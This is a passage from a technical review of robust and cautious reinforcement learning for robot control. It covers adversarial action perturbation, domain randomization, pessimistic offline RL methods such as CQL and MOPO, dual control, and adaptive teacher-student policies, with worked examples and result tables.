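Here $a$ is the controller's action, $\bar a$ is the adversary's, and $\beta$ is the adversary's share. They compare this version to an error in the robot's mass, which also acts at every step. They prove that the probabilistic version is a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular set, so the designer specifies the whole set with one number.

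Tessler and colleagues tuned the method on Hopper, mainly by testing adversary shares from 1 to 20 per cent, and settled on 10 per cent for both versions. They then tried these settings on other simulated robots. In most tasks, both versions beat the ordinary method, with and without disturbances, but the probabilistic version did worse than it on the inverted pendulum. They suggest that the settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was strong enough to stop the controller from balancing the pole at all.

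Their ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, suggest that the gains came from effects on learning. In one, the adversary did not interfere while the robot collected experience, but the controller still learned to maximize its return against the adversary. The noisy version kept most of its gain, which suggests that the robust objective itself improved learning, perhaps by preventing overfitting. The probabilistic version needed both the objective and the interference. It beat the baseline even when trained without the random noise that such methods usually add for exploration, so the adversary's actions seem to have provided enough exploration.

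Tessler and colleagues normally updated the controller several times for each update of the adversary, and reversing this ratio made the results worse. In theory, the order in which the two are optimised should make no difference to the probabilistic version. They suggest that the controller received too few updates, or that a stronger adversary drove it more quickly towards a poor solution. A policy trained against a strong adversary may therefore perform badly because of the training procedure as well as the objective.

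In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) re-tested Tessler and colleagues' method against ordinary training and their own method. Their results for its nominal performance were much less favourable than the earlier ones. The strongest attack in their table picks, at every step, the small change in action that does the most harm over the rest of the run.

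| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Tessler, no attack | Nie, no attack | Ordinary, strongest attack | Tessler, strongest attack | Nie, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 705 | 6,228 | 719 | 56 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 2,616 | 4,725 | 740 | 1,070 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 2,865 | 3,618 | 621 | 806 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 1,461 | 12,088 | 2,941 | 676 | 3,228 |

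The older method lost 34 per cent of the nominal return on Walker2d and 9 per cent on Hopper, and did somewhat better under the strongest attack. That trade defines caution, although the gains under attack are about as large as the variation between runs. On Ant (a four-legged robot) and HalfCheetah, the policies learned badly, losing about 85 per cent of the nominal return and also doing worse under attack. The re-test does not refute Tessler and colleagues' results, because it used a different learning algorithm and came from researchers who were promoting a competing method. It does show that the nominal gains depend on how the policies are trained.

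Nie and colleagues' method learns a second estimate of return, without using an adversary network. This estimate assumes that the worst small change in action will occur at every future step. The controller maximizes a weighted mixture of this estimate and the ordinary one, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary estimate. The controller is therefore trained directly for nominal performance as well, which may be why the method avoids the losses in the table. More weight on the ordinary estimate gave better results under weak attacks but worse results under strong ones.

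When the two estimates imply opposite changes to the policy, as they sometimes do, Nie and colleagues remove the part of each change that opposes the other. Without this correction, the nominal HalfCheetah score fell from 12,088 to 10,458. Worst-case and nominal return therefore conflict during training, even when the finished policy beats an ordinary one on both.

### One adversary or several

A controller trained against one adversary can learn to rely on that adversary's behavior. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary creates wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push back against it and may become unstable when the wind stops. If strong wind could come from either side, the robot has to walk carefully, according to the paper.

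The researchers tested the idea by training controllers against one, three or five adversaries, drawing one at random for each run. A controller trained against a single adversary did well against it but poorly against adversaries from other training runs. Controllers trained against three kept most of their performance when they faced adversaries from other training runs.

The researchers then changed the friction of individual body parts and measured the average reward over ten training runs. On Hopper, the average was 472 with no adversary, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. Domain randomization reached 1,636, but it had directly varied the robot's mass and friction during training. On HalfCheetah, training with five adversaries gave 6,406, compared with 5,592 for ordinary training. On Ant, the number of adversaries made little difference: the average was 3,206 with one and 3,272 with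 three.

Adding adversaries did not always improve robustness, which peaked at about three on Hopper. The researchers suspect that each adversary in a larger group had too little experience to learn from, but they did not confirm this. The experiments measured reward under altered physics, not walking speed or margin, so the prediction of careful walking remains untested.

A simulated lunar lander showed signs of the same reliance on the adversary. In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained it while an attack altered its engine commands at every step. With a limit that concentrated the change on one engine control, the lander scored 2.21 when tested without an attack, the same as an ordinary lander. With a limit that spread the change over both controls, it scored 1.74. Under attack, the ordinary lander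 dropped below 0.8, while the adversarially trained landers scored 2.39 and 2.00, both higher than without an attack.

If the attack had only hindered the landers, removing it should have raised their scores. The landers may have adapted to engine commands that always differed slightly from their own, although the score differences are small compared with the spread. In this task, a score between 1.0 and 2.5 means the lander touched down but kept its engine running, so the lost nominal reward may reflect wasted fuel rather than a slower or safer descent.

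### Average case against worst case in linear control

Linear systems allow a cleaner comparison because their best controllers are easier to calculate. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to design a controller after estimating a system's dynamics from $N$ experiments. *Certainty equivalence* treats the estimate as exact. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over a region around the estimate that probably contains the true system. The paper's version of robust control uses the same region, but minimizes the largest gap between the controller's cost on a system and the lowest possible cost for that system.

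One of their examples shows why an engineer might accept a worst-case controller. The error grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step if nobody corrects it, but the engineer's estimate is 1.01. Because control effort is heavily penalised, the controller designed for the estimate removes only 4.2 per cent of the error per step. The true error keeps growing by about 0.8 per cent per step, and the long-run cost is infinite. Suppose the engineer instead allows for any factor between 0.92 and 1.10 and designs for the largest. Here too, designing for the worst case gives a stronger correction, about 19.5 per cent of the error per step by the standard formula. This controller keeps the true system stable, although its cost is about 29 per cent above that of the best controller for that system, which removes 10.6 per cent.

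With more experiments, every controller approaches the best possible one, and the remaining question is how fast. Fujinami and colleagues derive upper limits on the excess cost. Apart from constants and smaller terms, these are

$$\text{average case: }\ \frac{1}{N}\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})\qquad\qquad\text{worst case: }\ \frac{d}{N}\,\lVert HF^{-1}\rVert$$

$F$ measures how much the experiments reveal about each of the $d$ unknown parameters, and $H$ measures how much an error in each one worsens performance. The average-case limit adds up the losses from uncertainty in the different directions, while the worst-case limit counts every direction as if its loss were as large as the largest one. If the losses in three directions are 10, 1 and 1, the average-case figure is 12 and the worst-case figure is 30. The average-case rate matches that of certainty equivalence, which is the best any method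 can achieve.

Fujinami and colleagues prove only an upper limit for robust control, so it could do better than that limit. They also simulated a three-dimensional system 500 times. Domain randomization and robust control both stabilized it with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed. With more experiments, domain randomization caught up with certainty equivalence, while robust control improved more slowly, which supports the difference between the methods.

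The theory explains the early advantage only for robust control. The proof for domain randomization requires more data than certainty equivalence needs, even though domain randomization needed less in the simulations. The analysis also assumes that the true system has the same linear form as the model. A real robot may differ from its simulator in ways that no choice of parameters can reproduce, and neither rate applies in that case.

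## Pessimism when learning from fixed data

Domain randomization and adversarial training both need a simulator in which the controller can try any action. Offline reinforcement learning has only a fixed log of data, so the controller cannot try an action missing from the log to correct a wrong guess about it.

### Why the learner overrates untried actions

The estimated value $Q(s,a)$ of an action usually comes from a neural network, which is trained on the actions in the log but also outputs estimates for all other actions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) attributes the failure of standard methods on fixed data to errors in the estimates for these other actions, which it calls *extrapolation error*. Standard methods choose the action with the highest estimate, however unreliable it is.

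Choosing the highest estimate favours those that are too high, so the errors do not cancel out. Suppose the log clearly shows that taking the bend at 2 metres per second is worth 10 points. Ten faster, untried speeds are actually worth 9 points each, and the network's estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is about 10.5 on average, and at least one exceeds 10 about four times in five, so the learner will usually prefer an untried speed that is worse than the familiar one.

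The error then spreads through *bootstrapping*, or estimating one value from another estimate. Q-learning's target for a logged action depends on the value of the best-rated action in the next state, and the log may not include that action even though it includes the state.

Suppose the car gains 0.1 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so its true return is 10. At every state, the network's estimate for some untried speed is 0.1 points higher than for the logged one, although the untried speed is no better. The target for the logged action is then 0.099 too high. Once the network has learned that target, the error carries over to the previous step, where another 0.099 is added. The total error approaches 0.099/(1 − 0.99), or 9.9 points. The learner then estimates a return of 19.9 points instead of 10, even for the speed that the log covers well.

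In ordinary reinforcement learning, the controller would try the overrated action, observe the result and correct the estimate, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They also note that offline training requires values for untried actions, but not for states outside the log. The policy can still reach unfamiliar states once it starts driving.

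*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) trained existing methods on logs of Atari video games, each produced by a single policy, and the methods did worse than the policy that had produced the log. The best-performing methods also had stable value estimates.

Avoiding this failure does not require accurate estimates for every action. Jiang and Xie explain why with a choice among three options. The numbers below are invented to illustrate that choice.

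| Option | True value | Estimate | Margin of error | Lowest plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 10.5 | 2 | 8.5 |
| B | 7.5 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

A learner that chooses the option with the highest estimate picks B and loses 3.5 points compared with A, the best option. A pessimistic learner compares the lowest plausible values and picks C, which loses 1 point. If the true values lie within the margins of error, the pessimistic learner's loss cannot exceed twice the margin on A, here 4 points. The log therefore has to cover one good option well, but it can contain almost no data on the bad ones.

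### An extra term in the loss

Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning, lowers doubtful estimates by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The squared error is the usual term, which pulls each estimate towards its bootstrapped target $y$. The term weighted by $\alpha$ is new. Minimizing it lowers the values of actions drawn from $\mu$, a distribution that in practice favours actions with high estimates, and raises the values of actions in the log $D$.

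If the estimates are separate entries in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives a simple solution for each action at a given state:

$$Q(a)=y(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

Here $\beta(a)$ is the share of the log's visits to that state in which the driver took action $a$. Suppose the driver entered the bend at 2 metres per second on 90 per cent of laps and at 2.4 on the rest. The ordinary targets are 10 points for the slower speed and 11 for the faster one, $\mu$ gives each speed half the weight, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The estimate for the slower speed is 10 − 0.5 × (0.5/0.9 − 1), or about 10.2. The estimate for the faster one is 11 − 0.5 × (0.5/0.1 − 1), or 9, so the learner now ranks the slower speed higher.

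With $\alpha=0.1$ the estimates are about 10.0 and 10.6, and the learner keeps the faster one. Kumar and colleagues' practical version makes $\mu$ grow with the exponential of the estimate. With $\alpha=0.5$, that version gives 10.2 and 9.6 in this example, so the order still reverses.

The correction depends on how often the driver chose each speed, not on how the laps ended. It may prevent a crash if 11 is an overestimate, but the car loses 1 point if the faster speed is worth 11.

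The estimate for the slower speed is slightly above its target, so the method does not lower every value. Its guarantee applies to the average value of the actions the policy takes. For a policy that chooses each speed half the time, that average is 9.6, below the 10.5 that the targets imply. Kumar and colleagues could have obtained a lower bound for every action by omitting the term that raises the values of logged actions. But a tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), warns that the penalty without that term tends to underestimate values too much.

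The penalty can shrink as the dataset grows. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, the weight needed for the guarantee is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to a state, so with a hundred times as much data, the weight can be about a tenth as large.

### A reward that falls with model uncertainty

A second approach builds a simulator from the log. *MOPO* (2020) trains a set of neural networks, an *ensemble*, to predict what follows each action, and then trains the policy on simulated runs in this learned model. The policy could exploit the model's errors, as it could with any inaccurate simulator. MOPO therefore reduces the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

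$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The function $u$ estimates the model's error, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Methods of this kind often measure uncertainty by how much the networks in an ensemble disagree, according to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026). *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the original MOPO experiments instead tried only one measure, the largest amount of randomness that any network in the ensemble predicted.

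Suppose the driver in the log always took the bend at about 2 metres per second, which earns 0.1 points per step. At that speed, the networks' predictions of the car's next position differ by 0.2 centimetres (one standard deviation). At 2.7 metres per second the car would earn 0.135 points per step, but the predictions differ by 3 centimetres. With disagreement measured in metres and $\lambda=2$, the penalised reward is 0.096 points per step at the slower speed and 0.075 at the faster one, so the policy drives slowly. If $\lambda$ were below 1.25, it would drive fast.

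The theorem in *MOPO* guarantees a return close to that of the best policy that stays where the model is reliable. If the model is perfect and its estimated error is zero everywhere, the penalty disappears and the method recovers the best policy for the real system. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the same penalized reward to train controllers for physical robots.

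Conservative Q-learning and MOPO explicitly penalize unfamiliar actions, which need not be dangerous. They can heavily penalize a gentle action because it is missing from the logged data, yet barely penalize one that leaves almost no safety margin if the data contain it thousands of times.

### A timid driver and a fast one

Suppose two people drive the same car on the same track with the nominal friction coefficient of 0.8, and each records a log. The timid driver always takes the 1-metre bend at 2 metres per second. The fast driver always takes it at 2.7, just under the limit of 2.8, and never slides off.

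A pessimistic learner trained on the timid log drives at about 2 metres per second, as in the MOPO example. Holding the bend at that speed needs a friction coefficient of only 0.41, so the car could lose almost half its grip and stay on the track. This policy is cautious in the full sense because it gives up speed for that margin.

With the fast log, the networks agree closely about 2.7 metres per second, which now earns 0.131 points per step after the penalty. If they disagree by 3 centimetres about the untried slower speed, it earns only 0.04. The reward and the penalty both favour driving fast, but at 2.7 metres per second the car needs a friction coefficient of 0.74 to hold the bend, so a little dust would send it off the track.

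The learner used the same reward, car and degree of pessimism both times. Its caution came entirely from the timid driver.

A pessimistic learner doesn't always copy the log so closely, because it can still choose among familiar actions. Adding the fast driver's laps to the timid driver's log removes the caution, because both speeds are then well covered and 2.7 earns the higher reward. Poor data can also make the policy worse. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed random behaviour into expert logs for two simulated robots, and conservative Q-learning scored lower as the random share grew.

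Recorded crashes would change the result for the fast driver. If some laps at 2.7 metres per second had ended off the track, the learner could estimate how often this happens and how much later reward the driver loses. If someone had deleted the failed laps, that speed would look safe. The effect of pessimism thus depends on what the log leaves out as well as on how the driver drove.

### The survival instinct

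Missing data can also make a policy safer. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest evidence in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 policies, many with deliberately wrong rewards. In standard logs of simulated robots, they replaced the reward at every step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They then tested the policies on the original task.

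The robots included Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Hopper's true reward gives points for staying upright and moving forward, so the negated reward takes points away for both. The scores below run from about 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert. Results for trained policies are averages over ten training runs. ATAC is an offline method that trains the policy against a deliberately pessimistic value estimate, and CQL is conservative Q-learning.

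| Log | Method | Score in the log | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | ATAC | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, random | ATAC | 1.2 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, mixed | ATAC | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | ATAC | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium | CQL | 62.0 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
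| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | ATAC | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium Hopper log, ATAC scored higher when trained with any of the wrong rewards than with the true one. The robot in the log fell after 457 steps on average, out of a possible 1,000. The policy trained with the true reward lasted 808 steps, and those trained with wrong rewards lasted at least 997.

Li and colleagues explain this by noting that recording stops when a robot falls. The log therefore contains nothing about what follows, and a pessimistic learner gives the unknown a very low value. Suppose every logged step earns zero and anything outside the log is worth −10. A policy that falls after 50 steps has a discounted return of about −6, while one that stays upright indefinitely has a return of 0. The learner keeps the robot upright even though staying upright earns no reward. Li and colleagues call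 this the *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately maximizes whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the log's states and actions.

Pessimism differs from imitation because its constraint applies to the whole future. Every action before a fall is in the log, so a policy that imitates the log can repeat those actions and fall too. Li and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a small grid where the goal was to reach a key and lava ended the run. Imitation failed, but the pessimistic learner reached the key when trained with each of the three wrong rewards.

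Good performance under a wrong reward also depends on the log. The log has to cover the best policy, and every policy that stays within it has to do well on the true task. Hopper and Walker2d logs often come close to this because the long recordings tend to be the good ones. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so staying within the log doesn't favour good running. On the HalfCheetah log in the table, ATAC scored between 41 and 47 with the wrong rewards, compared with 91.5 with the true one. The mixed Hopper log came from many different policies and contains several ways to stay upright, some of them slow.

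Li and colleagues' conditions for safety alone are weaker. The log must contain only safe states, and some safe policy must be able to stay within the logged data, but the reward can be anything.

The Hopper and Walker2d results are less surprising than the table suggests, because Li and colleagues deleted the moments of falling from the logs before training with wrong rewards. Otherwise, falling would have been familiar from the data. When they made the same deletion but kept the true reward, ATAC on the random Hopper log lasted 567 steps, up from 79. With zero reward it lasted 714 steps, and the variation between runs is large enough to explain the difference from 567. Much of the gain in survival on that log therefore comes from editing the data.

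In the same check on Walker2d, conservative Q-learning scored 2.1 with the true reward but the falls deleted, about as low as with zero or random rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes unstable without a signal that marks the end of an episode. The wrong rewards may therefore have little to do with conservative Q-learning's poor scores in the table.

They also tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each log and each reward, choosing the setting that scored best on the true task. The final results come from fresh training runs, but the tuning still used information that someone without the true reward would lack.

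To test whether the method could learn to avoid specified hazards, Li and colleagues took 16 logs from a benchmark for safe control, removed every step that had incurred a safety cost, and trained ordinary offline methods, including ATAC, on the rest. ATAC kept its cost within the limit on 9 of the 16 logs. The best specialised method for each log did so on 7, even though these methods were given the full data and the limit. On the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's cost was about 3 to 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

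This safety is only partly a by-product of pessimism. The objective has no term for danger, but someone removed the dangerous steps from the data, or a simulator stopped recording when the robot fell, so the designer's view of danger shaped the data instead of the reward. In the same way, a racing log that stops at the track edge could teach a car to stay on the track. If the log also included the car bouncing off a wall, hitting walls would be familiar behaviour, and pessimism would not discourage it.

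The experiments also don't show that uncertain dynamics made the policies trade speed for safety margin. On the medium Hopper dataset, ATAC's policies trained with wrong rewards survived longer and scored higher than those trained with the true reward. On Walker2d, they survived slightly longer and scored 10 to 14 points lower, but the wrong rewards had also removed any incentive to walk fast.

### Whether pessimism is still needed

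More varied data should reduce the need for pessimism, and *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) cites an earlier observation that it may do so. If the racing log included laps at every speed and many slides, few outcomes would be left to guess. The penalty would then have little effect, and any caution would have to come from the low rewards recorded for crashes. In Li and colleagues' mixed logs, however, greater variety also made the policies depend more on a correct reward.

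The size of the log alone is a poor guide, because a million laps by the timid driver give no information about driving at 2.7 metres per second. How a method distributes its pessimism matters too. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) claims in its subtitle that the structure "is more important than the amount of pessimism". This is consistent with the earlier point that a uniform penalty leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

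Relying less on bootstrapping can also limit overestimation. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses long simulated runs in a learned model, and Ni and colleagues cite its results as evidence that such runs can control overestimation without a conservative penalty. In the earlier example, where the untried speed looked 0.1 points too good at every state, the error grew to 9.9 points. If the learner instead adds up 100 simulated rewards before it uses a value estimate, the error settles at about 0.06, because discounting reduces the estimate's weight to 37 per cent. This assumes an accurate model. A poor model's mistakes can accumulate over 100 steps, and the policy could learn to exploit them.

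When the log contains laps on both sides of an obstacle, a simple policy that outputs one bell curve over steering angles may centre the curve on the obstacle. A more expressive *flow policy*, which transforms random noise into an action through a learned series of steps, can represent both routes instead of averaging them. But the value estimates for unlogged actions are still guesses.

Some methods with flow policies have no explicit penalty on values but may still be pessimistic. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, assume that this pessimism comes from the data. Failed or mediocre runs dominate many modern logs, and bootstrapping spreads their low returns to other states. On a robotic manipulation task, the value estimates from offline training stayed low even during later fine-tuning. The policy loss they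 describe also penalizes unfamiliar actions directly, through a term that keeps actions close to those of a policy that imitates the log, so these methods are still pessimistic.

Ni and colleagues acknowledge that relaxing explicit conservatism brings back overestimation, and that some conservatism may still be necessary. They mainly argue that a policy that can keep learning after training should treat untried actions as uncertain rather than bad, and use its experience to find out which of the dynamics consistent with the logged data are the real ones. They credit Ghosh and colleagues (2022) with showing early on, in a simple choice problem, that such an adaptive policy can outperform every fixed one.

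## Controllers that can find out which dynamics they face

A task is *partially observed* when the policy's observations leave out something that affects what happens next, such as tyre grip. A memoryless policy then has to compromise, often by driving slowly, while an adaptive policy can work out the grip and adjust its driving. Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute their racing car's slower laps to its lack of memory, but they did not train a version with memory to check.

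### A braking test on the first lap

In the hidden-limit example with $w=2$, the top safe speed on a bend lies between 8 and 12, and the best fixed speed is 8. Suppose a driver takes the same bend on ten laps and its limit never changes. Driving at 8 every time earns 80 points. Another driver takes the bend at 8 on the first lap, but brakes hard on the straight before it and works out the limit from when the tyres start to slip. This driver takes the other nine laps exactly at the limit, which is 10 on average, and so earns an average total of 98 points.

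Testing the brakes helps more when the range is wider. At $w=8$ the best fixed speed is 9. A driver who keeps to that speed earns about 51 points on average, because nearly half the runs end in a crash on the first lap. A driver who starts at 2, tests the brakes and then drives at the limit averages 92 points and never crashes.

If there is no straight, the driver can learn only by taking the bend faster, and the value of memory depends on the penalty for a slide. Suppose a slide loses the driver only that lap's points. The driver can then try 9.6 once, keep to it if the tyres hold and otherwise return to 8. This strategy earns 86.4 points on average at $w=2$.

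If a slide ends the run, the driver should not try going faster than 8. At this range, the expected loss from extra speed on a single bend is larger than the expected gain, and driving ten laps raises both in the same proportion. The driver therefore stays at 8 and never discovers that the tyres could take more, because they never slip at that speed.

### Restraint and probing

Control theorists have studied this conflict since Alexander Feldbaum's work in 1960. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), Feldbaum observed that the controller of an uncertain process has to steer it towards a goal and also disturb it to learn how it responds. He called this *dual control*.

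Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the expected cost of an action $u$ into three parts:

$$J(u)=J_D(u)+J_C(u)+J_P(u)$$

$J_D$ is what the cost would be if the controller's estimates were exact. The caution term $J_C$ reflects uncertainty that the action cannot remove but can magnify, since a large action with a poorly known effect makes the next state hard to predict. The probing term $J_P$ is the cost of the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions. In the main example, $J_P$ falls as the action grows, because a larger action reveals more about its own effect.

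That example has a state that drifts upwards unless the controller pushes it down:

$$x'=0.7\,x+b\,u+3.5+\text{noise}$$

The controller acts twice, and the cost grows with the squares of the state and the action. The action's effect $b$ is unknown, with an estimate of −0.5 and a variance of 0.5, so the action has about a one in four chance of pushing the state the wrong way. Bar-Shalom and Tse also varied the settings. The table gives the first action in three of their cases, with the average cost over 10,000 simulated runs in brackets. Costs are comparable only within a row.

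| Case | Estimate treated as exact | Allows for uncertainty, ignores future learning | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect probably negative | 2.53 (18.16) | 1.71 (17.24) | 1.63 (17.23) |
| Effect as likely to be positive as negative | 0 (24.10) | 0 (24.10) | 1.67 (17.60) |
| Effect probably negative, no cost on the first state reached | 0.34 (0.656) | 0.49 (0.633) | 0.85 (0.605) |

When the effect is probably negative, uncertainty cuts the first action by about a third. Planning to learn changes almost nothing, because an action of that size already reveals a good deal about $b$. When the sign of the effect is completely uncertain, a controller that ignores future learning takes no action and so learns nothing about the effect. The best controller acts anyway, observes which way the state moves and lowers the cost by 27 per cent. If the first state reached carries no cost, experimenting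 adds little to the total, and uncertainty makes the controller bolder, with a best first action two and a half times the one for a known effect.

A controller that looks only one step ahead can stop learning. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture from the Technical University of Denmark, Ritschel (2026) gives a rule for such a controller that, without the terms for other uncertain parameters, is the same as Brainard's rule for a central bank. If the estimated effect of the action is 1 and the variance of that estimate is 4, the controller closes only 20 per cent of the gap. Noise easily hides the result of such a small action, so if the true effect drifts, the estimate becomes less certain and the next action is even smaller. Ritschel calls this the *turn-off phenomenon* and considers the rule unsuitable for systems that change over time. His remedies include a minimum action size,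 an added test signal and a penalty on the remaining uncertainty.

*Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019) describes dual control as *explicit* when the objective includes such a term for learning. In *implicit* dual control, the controller probes only because it takes into account how the information will improve its later performance. Maximizing the ordinary return can therefore produce probing as well as caution. Computing the best such controller is impractical for all but very small problems, but a policy with memory that maximizes its return over randomized episodes approximates it.

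Probing has no value if the controller's actions don't affect the accuracy of its estimates. It is dangerous when only actions close to failure are informative, as on the bend without a straight. Recent work such as *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) tries to combine probing with safety.

### A teacher that knows the true parameters

Long tests are also risky for walking robots, because a robot with an unsuitable policy may fall and break while it collects data. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) consider even three to five minutes of walking impractical. (This is a different Kumar from the one who worked on conservative Q-learning.) Their method, rapid motor adaptation, does the learning in simulation, so the real robot only has to make a quick estimate of the dynamics it faces. They used the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms.

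Training has two stages. In the first, the simulator supplies the true values of 17 parameters, including the load and its position, the strength of each motor and the friction of the ground. One network compresses them into 8 numbers, and a second network, the walking policy, receives these along with the robot's state. The two networks learn together by reinforcement learning and form a *teacher* that always has access to the true dynamics.

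The real robot cannot measure the 17 values, so in the second stage a *student* network learns to estimate the 8 numbers from the last half second of states and actions. It can do this because the difference between a joint's commanded and actual movement depends on load and friction. During this stage, the policy controls the simulated robot using the student's estimates, so the student also learns from situations that its mistakes create. On the real robot, the student updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second.

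Kumar and colleagues compared the method with others in simulation. The parameter ranges were slightly wider than in training, and the parameters could change during an episode. The results are averages over three trained policies, with 1,000 episodes for each.

| Controller | Success | Time before falling (share of episode) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, domain randomization | 62.4% | 0.80 | 1.13 |
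| Policy with direct estimates of the physical parameters | 56.5% | 0.74 | 1.17 |
| Policy with the student's estimates | 73.5% | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| Policy with the true values | 76.2% | 0.86 | 1.35 |

The student recovers most of the teacher's advantage over the fixed policy. Estimating the physical parameters themselves worked less well, perhaps because different combinations can have the same effect on the robot's movements. The 8 numbers need to capture only what should change the robot's behaviour.

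Kumar and colleagues call the fixed policy very conservative. It covered 16 per cent less distance than the adaptive one, and it was still about 10 per cent slower after a rough allowance for its earlier falls. It also fell more often, so moving slowly did not make it safer in these tests. The reward may partly explain the slowness, since it penalizes effort, jerky movement and hard footfalls. When those penalties were at full strength from the start, the robot learned to stay in place.

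The real robot's behavior looks more like caution when the student is switched off. With more than 8 kilograms on its back, it rarely fell but did not move forward. With the student on, it carried 12 kilograms, about its own weight, with a high success rate. However, the comparison has only five trials per condition, and the policy without the student lacked an input it had learned to rely on. When the robot slipped on oily plastic, the student's estimate changed, the robot recovered its walking rhythm, and its knee torque settled slightly higher, so it adapted by using more force rather than by slowing down.

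A teacher that always knows the dynamics can't show how to act when the student is unsure of them. In the hidden-limit example, the teacher would drive at the limit. A student that minimizes its average squared error, as Kumar and colleagues' student does, would estimate the limit as 10 before it had any evidence. The car would then take the first bend at 10 and crash half the time, whereas a policy trained on its own return would start at 8. A robot that learns enough from half a second of walking may rarely have this problem. Lee recommends evaluating the student as the final controller, which would reveal the problem.

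### Memory without a teacher

A policy trained only on its return can also learn to identify the dynamics. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a *recurrent* policy, a network that carries memory from step to step, to turn a cube in a human-like robot hand. Randomization started at zero and widened automatically during training. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

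The team then ran 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 cube flips. The policy eventually needed about 4 seconds per flip, but the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer, and early flips failed more often. When the team wiped the policy's memory mid-trial, the flips slowed down again for a while. When they kept the memory but randomly drew new physics, failures rose more than after a memory wipe, probably because the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.

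After a few seconds, a separate small network could predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was above 80 per cent, although the policy had not been explicitly trained to store the size. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50 to 60 per cent, little better than guessing. The team suggests that mass matters less when the policy turns the cube slowly and deliberately.

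The first flips were slow but also failed more often, so the slowness was not caution. Part of the delay came from the cube's awkward starting position, which is why wiping the memory later caused a shorter delay than the first flip had. The team did not compare the policy with a memoryless one, so the experiment does not measure how much the adaptation helped. Peng and colleagues made that comparison in a much smaller test on a robot arm, and the policy with memory succeeded more often. On the real hand, OpenAI's best policy completed a full sequence of 43 moves in 2 of 10 trials.

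*VIRAL* (2025) reports that, on a humanoid robot that walks and handles objects, student policies with access to recent history consistently beat one that saw only the present, and that longer histories helped further.

For some sets of dynamics, a memoryless controller has no safe option to fall back on. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers groups of linear systems that no single memoryless linear controller can stabilize, although one with a short memory can. A simple case of this is an error that follows $x'=a\,x+u$, where $a$ is either 0 or 3. The correction $u=-Kx$ makes the error die out only if $a-K$ lies between −1 and 1. That requires a $K$ between −1 and 1 in one system and between 2 and 4 in the other, so no value works for both. The rule

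$$u_t=-1.5\,x_t-0.8\,x_{t-1}$$

also uses the previous error, and it works for both. It never identifies $a$, and it involves no restraint.

### A drone that gained nothing from memory

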